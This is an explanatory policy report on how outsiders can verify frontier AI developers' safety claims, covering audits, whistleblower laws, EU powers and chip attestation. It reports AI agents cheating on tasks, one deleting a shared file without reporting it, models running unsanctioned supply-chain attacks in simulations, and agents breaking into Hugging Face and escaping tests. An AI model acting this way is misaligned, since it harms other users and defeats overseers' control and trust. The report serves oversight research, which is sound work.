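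Penalties for false statements can discourage a company from looking for problems, just as lawsuits over incidents can. A regulator can require the company to run a difficult test, but then has to verify that the company ran it properly.

### Could the company's records check one another?

The objection to the second premise is that holding evidence is not the same as controlling it. A large training run leaves traces in chip logs, spending records, electricity bills, staff calendars and hundreds of messages. To hide it, a company would have to alter or withhold many of these and keep the rest consistent. Suppose the company must alter ten records, and an auditor has a 10% chance of spotting each alteration. If the chances are independent, the auditor spots at least one with probability:

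1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

Cross-checks can be simple. METR found the original survey answers by reading two of Anthropic's own documents side by side. Cross-checks work well for large events that involved many people but badly for small ones, because switching off a filter for an hour may leave only one line in one log. They also fail if the company chooses which records to hand over, since it can choose ones that agree. They are much more reliable when the auditor personally chooses the sample, particularly if some of the records come from a supplier or a customer.

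### Does a company gain more from candour in the long run?

A developer will deal with the same regulators, evaluators and customers for years. If they catch it deceiving them once, they will trust it less from then on, so honesty may benefit it more than a single favourable finding would. Anthropic's conduct fits this reply to the third premise. It told METR about the mistaken answer on training and the public about the fourth break-in. It may also have simply wanted to be honest, which would help just as much.

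The reply is weaker when the deception would probably never be discovered, because the company would keep both the gain and its reputation. It is also weaker when a single decision matters more to the company than years of goodwill. For example, a developer that believes it is weeks away from a decisive lead over its competitors might take a risk with its reputation that it would never take for a routine release.

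Repeated dealings encourage the company to be candid, but they may also make the evaluator less willing to criticize it. An evaluator that studies frontier models has only a handful of developers to work with. If it falls out with one, it loses a large part of its field, while the developer can find another evaluator.

### Can a verifier treat silence as bad news?

Economists have an answer to the fourth premise. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that a seller may be unable to profit from hiding bad news, because buyers will infer it from the seller's silence.

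Suppose companies have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each can prove its score but cannot fake it. At first, customers assume a silent company is average and give it a 50. Every company above 50 then does better by publishing its score. The companies still silent now average 25, so every company above 25 publishes too. This continues until only a company scoring 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Customers then know every score, even though no one required the companies to disclose them.

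The result requires customers to know that each company has a score. Suppose instead that half of the companies, good and bad alike, never ran the test. Customers then cannot tell whether a silent company is hiding a poor result or has none, so companies with scores above about 41 publish, while those below do better by staying silent. Silence is still mildly bad news, but customers can no longer use it to identify the worst companies. Employers' silence under New York City's hiring law is ambiguous for a similar reason.

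Withholding information also suggests a problem only when a safe company could disclose it without much harm to itself, and in frontier AI it often could not. Safe and unsafe companies both have good reasons to keep their security measures and training methods secret. If every developer redacts the same kind of passage, a reader cannot infer from a redaction that the company is unsafe. METR's right to disclose whether its findings relied on redacted material partly addresses this, because the reader at least learns whether the missing material matters to the findings.

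Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors assume the worst when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as standards for financial audits already allow. This approach is most useful when the auditor has asked for something specific. For example, a developer that will not produce its March monitoring logs should not receive a clean finding for March. But the auditor must know that the logs exist and be willing to withhold the finding, and an auditor worried about next year's contract may be unwilling to do so.

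An auditor can draw an inference when a company refuses a request for a model, but not when the auditor has never heard of the model and so never requests it.

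## Evidence and powers outside the company's control

An engineer who helped train a model can tell an auditor about it when the auditor would not otherwise know to ask. Evidence can also come from people who test the product as customers, officials who can demand records, evaluators who work in the company's offices, and the chips that run the models. All of these sources still rely on the company for something, and the claims each can settle depend on what that is.

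### Testing released products

In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on Gray Swan's own safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

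Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 scenarios, several times each, and averaged the share of runs in which they cheated. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs.

The developers had little influence over these results. Gray Swan writes the tests, keeps them secret so nobody can train a model on them, and publishes every result. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

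A high cheating rate needs no confirmation from the developer, but a low one proves less. The margin of error around Opus 5.5's 4.1% runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and a rare but dangerous behaviour may not show up at all. Suppose an agent attacks an outside system in one run out of 10,000. The chance that a tester sees an attack in 1,000 runs is:

1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 10%

An agent that attacks in one of every 10,000 runs will attack about 100 times a day if customers start a million runs a day. The developer's logs may record those attacks, so the developer usually has far better evidence about rare events than an outside tester could realistically collect.

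Gray Swan also cannot open an account for a model that a developer uses only internally. Some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, so no customer could have found out beforehand what those agents would do.

A tester needs the developer's help to get further. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes simulations that the institute ran before OpenAI released the model, with the filters that normally block hacking turned off. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in them more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. An ordinary customer could not have run these tests, and OpenAI was not obliged by British law to allow them.

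### Employees who come forward

An employee can reveal things that outside tests can't, such as that a safeguard was off in March or that a manager overruled a warning. But employees who come forward can lose a lot of money. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, which put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after media coverage and that the law offered him little protection.

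California's frontier law now forbids developers from preventing or punishing certain reports by employees, and Illinois's will do the same from January 1, 2027. Both protect a "covered employee", someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This employee may report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The report may go to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the employee every month. They must inform their officers and directors every quarter, except any the employee has accused.

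California also eases the employee's burden of proof in court. Under the text AGORA reproduces, a dismissed employee has to show only that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

This rule is valuable because outsiders can rarely establish why a company dismissed someone. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. The frontier law might not have helped her, because a product's risks to children do not normally meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

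The Illinois act provides weaker remedies. It bans retaliation but does not include California's rule on proof, give employees a right to sue, or set a civil penalty for retaliation. An employee punished by a developer would have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act, which does allow lawsuits.

California's version has gaps too. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that "covered employee" could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees, but only when they report lawbreaking, not dangers that are legal. Neither law protects contractors or outside evaluators,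 although developers often hire them to test their models. SB 53 also doesn't cover reports of a danger that might kill 49 people, because it sets a higher threshold.

A report may lead to no action even when the law protects the employee who makes it. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, so the employee's own lawsuit is a greater risk to a developer. The protections in both frontier laws cover reports to officials and colleagues, whereas Kokotajlo wanted to be free to warn the public.

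The chance that someone comes forward depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose 40 employees know about a hidden breach, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is:

1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 55%

If only five employees know, the chance of a report falls to about 10%. A company can therefore make a report less likely by telling fewer people. This may not look suspicious, because companies also restrict information for legitimate security reasons.

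A tip seldom proves a breach by itself. An auditor or official can use it to decide which logs to ask for, but the company still has those logs.

### Powers to demand evidence

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. It can also evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if this material is not enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating a serious risk across the EU. For these evaluations, it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can then order the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in August.

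For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. At a 10% chance of detection, the expected fine is as much as €60 million, compared with $100,000 for a single violation in California. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access or giving an incomplete or misleading answer, even if the withheld evidence would not have revealed a breach.

The Commission still has to suspect that an answer is incomplete. Its evaluators also need a way to check that the model they receive is the one customers use. If the lawyers who read the Act's research exemption broadly are right, these powers do not cover a developer's tests before release, and OpenAI's agents escaped during such tests.

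The US government has sought earlier access to models, but on terms the public cannot read. An executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked President Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but argued that officials could keep a model from the public under rules only the largest companies had seen, and that Congress needed to see the rules before writing its own. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration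 was still refusing to release information about the framework.

Officials may learn a great deal about a model in 30 days, but the public learns much less. If a developer announces that its model has been through federal review, readers cannot tell which tests the government ran, what result it required or what it would have done if the model had failed.

### Evaluators inside the company

An official who writes to a company has to know already what to ask for, while an evaluator who works in the building can find out by reading internal messages, sitting in on meetings and talking to the engineers. Anthropic voluntarily gave METR such access after Amodei's September promise, but kept the right to redact the evidence behind METR's conclusions.

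The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the draft has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Some California lawmakers also want independent safety auditors stationed in the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

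The voluntary and compulsory versions differ most when the company and the evaluator are in dispute. The voluntary version has the advantage of already existing, but Anthropic, which agreed to METR's access, could withdraw its agreement. A law could remove that choice and would also cover developers that would never have volunteered. Redaction matters less if the evaluator works for the government, because the regulator can act on evidence that the public never sees, though the public would then have to trust the regulator.

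Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for compulsory testing of the most capable models by a government agency or by private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. He does not present voluntary access as a substitute for law.

Critics of both versions worry that evaluators who share an office with a company's staff will come to see things as the staff do. The two groups eat together and rely on the same people for help, and the evaluators may hope for a job at the company. Research on factory audits supports this worry. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before.

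Placing evaluators inside a company can achieve little if they still rely on the company for evidence. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades its London staff had made, although a US bank regulator had about 65 examiners based at the bank. The examiners had the right to see almost anything, but they relied on the bank to send them reports. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had failed to deliver some regular reports on the unit responsible, and that the examiners had not noticed.

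The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, limits how long they can stay at one site. AI evaluators could rotate too, although a developer might object to receiving someone who had just spent two years with a competitor. Alternatively, resident evaluators could gather the evidence, and colleagues who never visit the company could write the verdict. The residents would still choose what to pass on, but they would not have to face the company's staff after giving it a failing verdict.

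### Evidence from the chips

Outsiders can estimate how much computing power a company has, because a training run large enough to fall under the frontier laws needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. The research group Epoch AI, for example, estimates the size of large data centers from satellite images and permits. These estimates do not show what the chips are used for. It is also uncertain which companies the frontier laws cover, because coverage depends on how much computing went into a model. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer.

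*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to check how a developer used its chips. During training, each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if the weights change. The developer would keep a full record of the training run. An inspector would later rerun a few stretches of it and check that the resulting weights matched the saved fingerprints. This would make the record hard to fake, and the inspector would not have to repeat the whole run. But the scheme requires inspectors to know where the chips are, and published experiments with such methods have used small models.

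A hardware report can settle a narrower question, which is whether a stated test ran on a stated model. It works in four steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the processor.
2. The developer loads the model and the agreed test program into a sealed part of the computer.
3. The processor takes a fingerprint of what is loaded and signs it with the key.
4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one.

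The weights and the questions stay secret. Nvidia already sells AI chips that can produce such reports. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used a sealed environment to run standard safety benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open model much smaller than frontier models.

The method assumes that nobody has tampered with the hardware, which usually belongs to the audited company. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server extract its secret keys using equipment that costs less than $1,000. With those keys, an attacker could make it look as if work had run in a sealed environment when it had not. An auditor could guard the server during the test or use a neutral data center, but only if the company agreed or the law required it.

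Cryptographic proofs can show which model produced an answer without relying on trusted chips. The developer first publishes a code that commits it to one set of weights without revealing them. It then produces a mathematical proof that each test answer came from those weights, and anyone can check the proof quickly. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) produced such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes a question, a test with 1,000 questions would take more than ten days, and frontier agents may work for hours on a single task. Newer methods are faster but not yet practical for frontier models.

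Even a perfect proof would confirm only that one model gave certain answers. The test might be poor, or customers might be using a different model. An auditor also couldn't use the proof to detect a model the company has kept secret, and so would still need a reliable account of all the company's computing.

### Public or private auditors

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, to find out when governments do the auditing themselves. The regimes cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. They divided each audit into three tasks: designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence.

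Public bodies did more of the work where a failure could badly harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, checking a company's claims was costly, the evidence was sensitive, or a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, they are heavily involved in collecting evidence, judging it and judging the auditors. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors.

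Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies help test advanced AI models directly where safety is at stake, especially when testers need to look inside the model. Under public oversight, private firms could audit governance and security and run tests that need only ordinary access. A public body might need hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU, and Stein and colleagues suggest paying for them partly with fees from the industry. Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering its act, but those developers will still pay their auditors directly.

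The comparison describes what governments do, but Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether those practices work. In aviation, their example of heavy public involvement, Boeing's employees made findings on the regulator's behalf, so a public body may be responsible for an audit and still depend on the company for the evidence.

Dividing an audit into tasks is still useful, because legislators can give them to different bodies. A private laboratory could test a frontier model while public officials chose the tests and judged the results. The laboratory could still do careless work to save money, but it could not please the developer with a lenient verdict.

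### The case against stronger outside powers

Cost is the easiest objection to answer. An agency employing 300 people at $300,000 a year each, including overheads, would cost $90 million a year. Split equally among six large developers, that is $15 million each, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion but 3% for one that only just crosses the $500 million threshold. A fee that rises with revenue would therefore be fairer than an equal one.

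Qualified people are harder to find than funding. An agency that hired 300 specialists would take many of them from developers' safety teams and independent evaluators, which might weaken existing checks. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies build expertise by carrying out audits themselves. The UK institute's tests suggest that a government can recruit capable people, but the institute took years to build its team, and models change within months.

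Developers also worry about leaks, with good reason. Every evaluator with deep access is another person a spy could bribe or hack, and weights stolen from a regulator are as dangerous as weights stolen from a company. In 2015 the US government revealed that hackers had taken the records of about 21.5 million people from its personnel agency. Evaluators can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises and taking no copies, as Illinois lets developers require. Yet Stein and colleagues found that governments tend to do more of the auditing themselves when the evidence is sensitive.

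Some people who otherwise want strong regulation worry about political misuse, because officials who can block a model can also punish a company that criticises them or favour one that supports them. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. The executive order issued ten days earlier had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the Lawfare analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. The department may have had good reasons, but without a published standard, outsiders could not judge whether it would have treated another company's models the same way.

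In his essay, Amodei proposes letting the government block a model only for unacceptable risks in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also calls for safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Amodei runs one of the companies that this power would restrain, so he has an interest in keeping it narrow. But the groups that wrote to Trump, which include critics of the industry, also objected to officials using such power under secret rules. If the government published its standard and gave written reasons for each decision, officials could still apply the standard unevenly, but a company that suspected this would have evidence to take to court.
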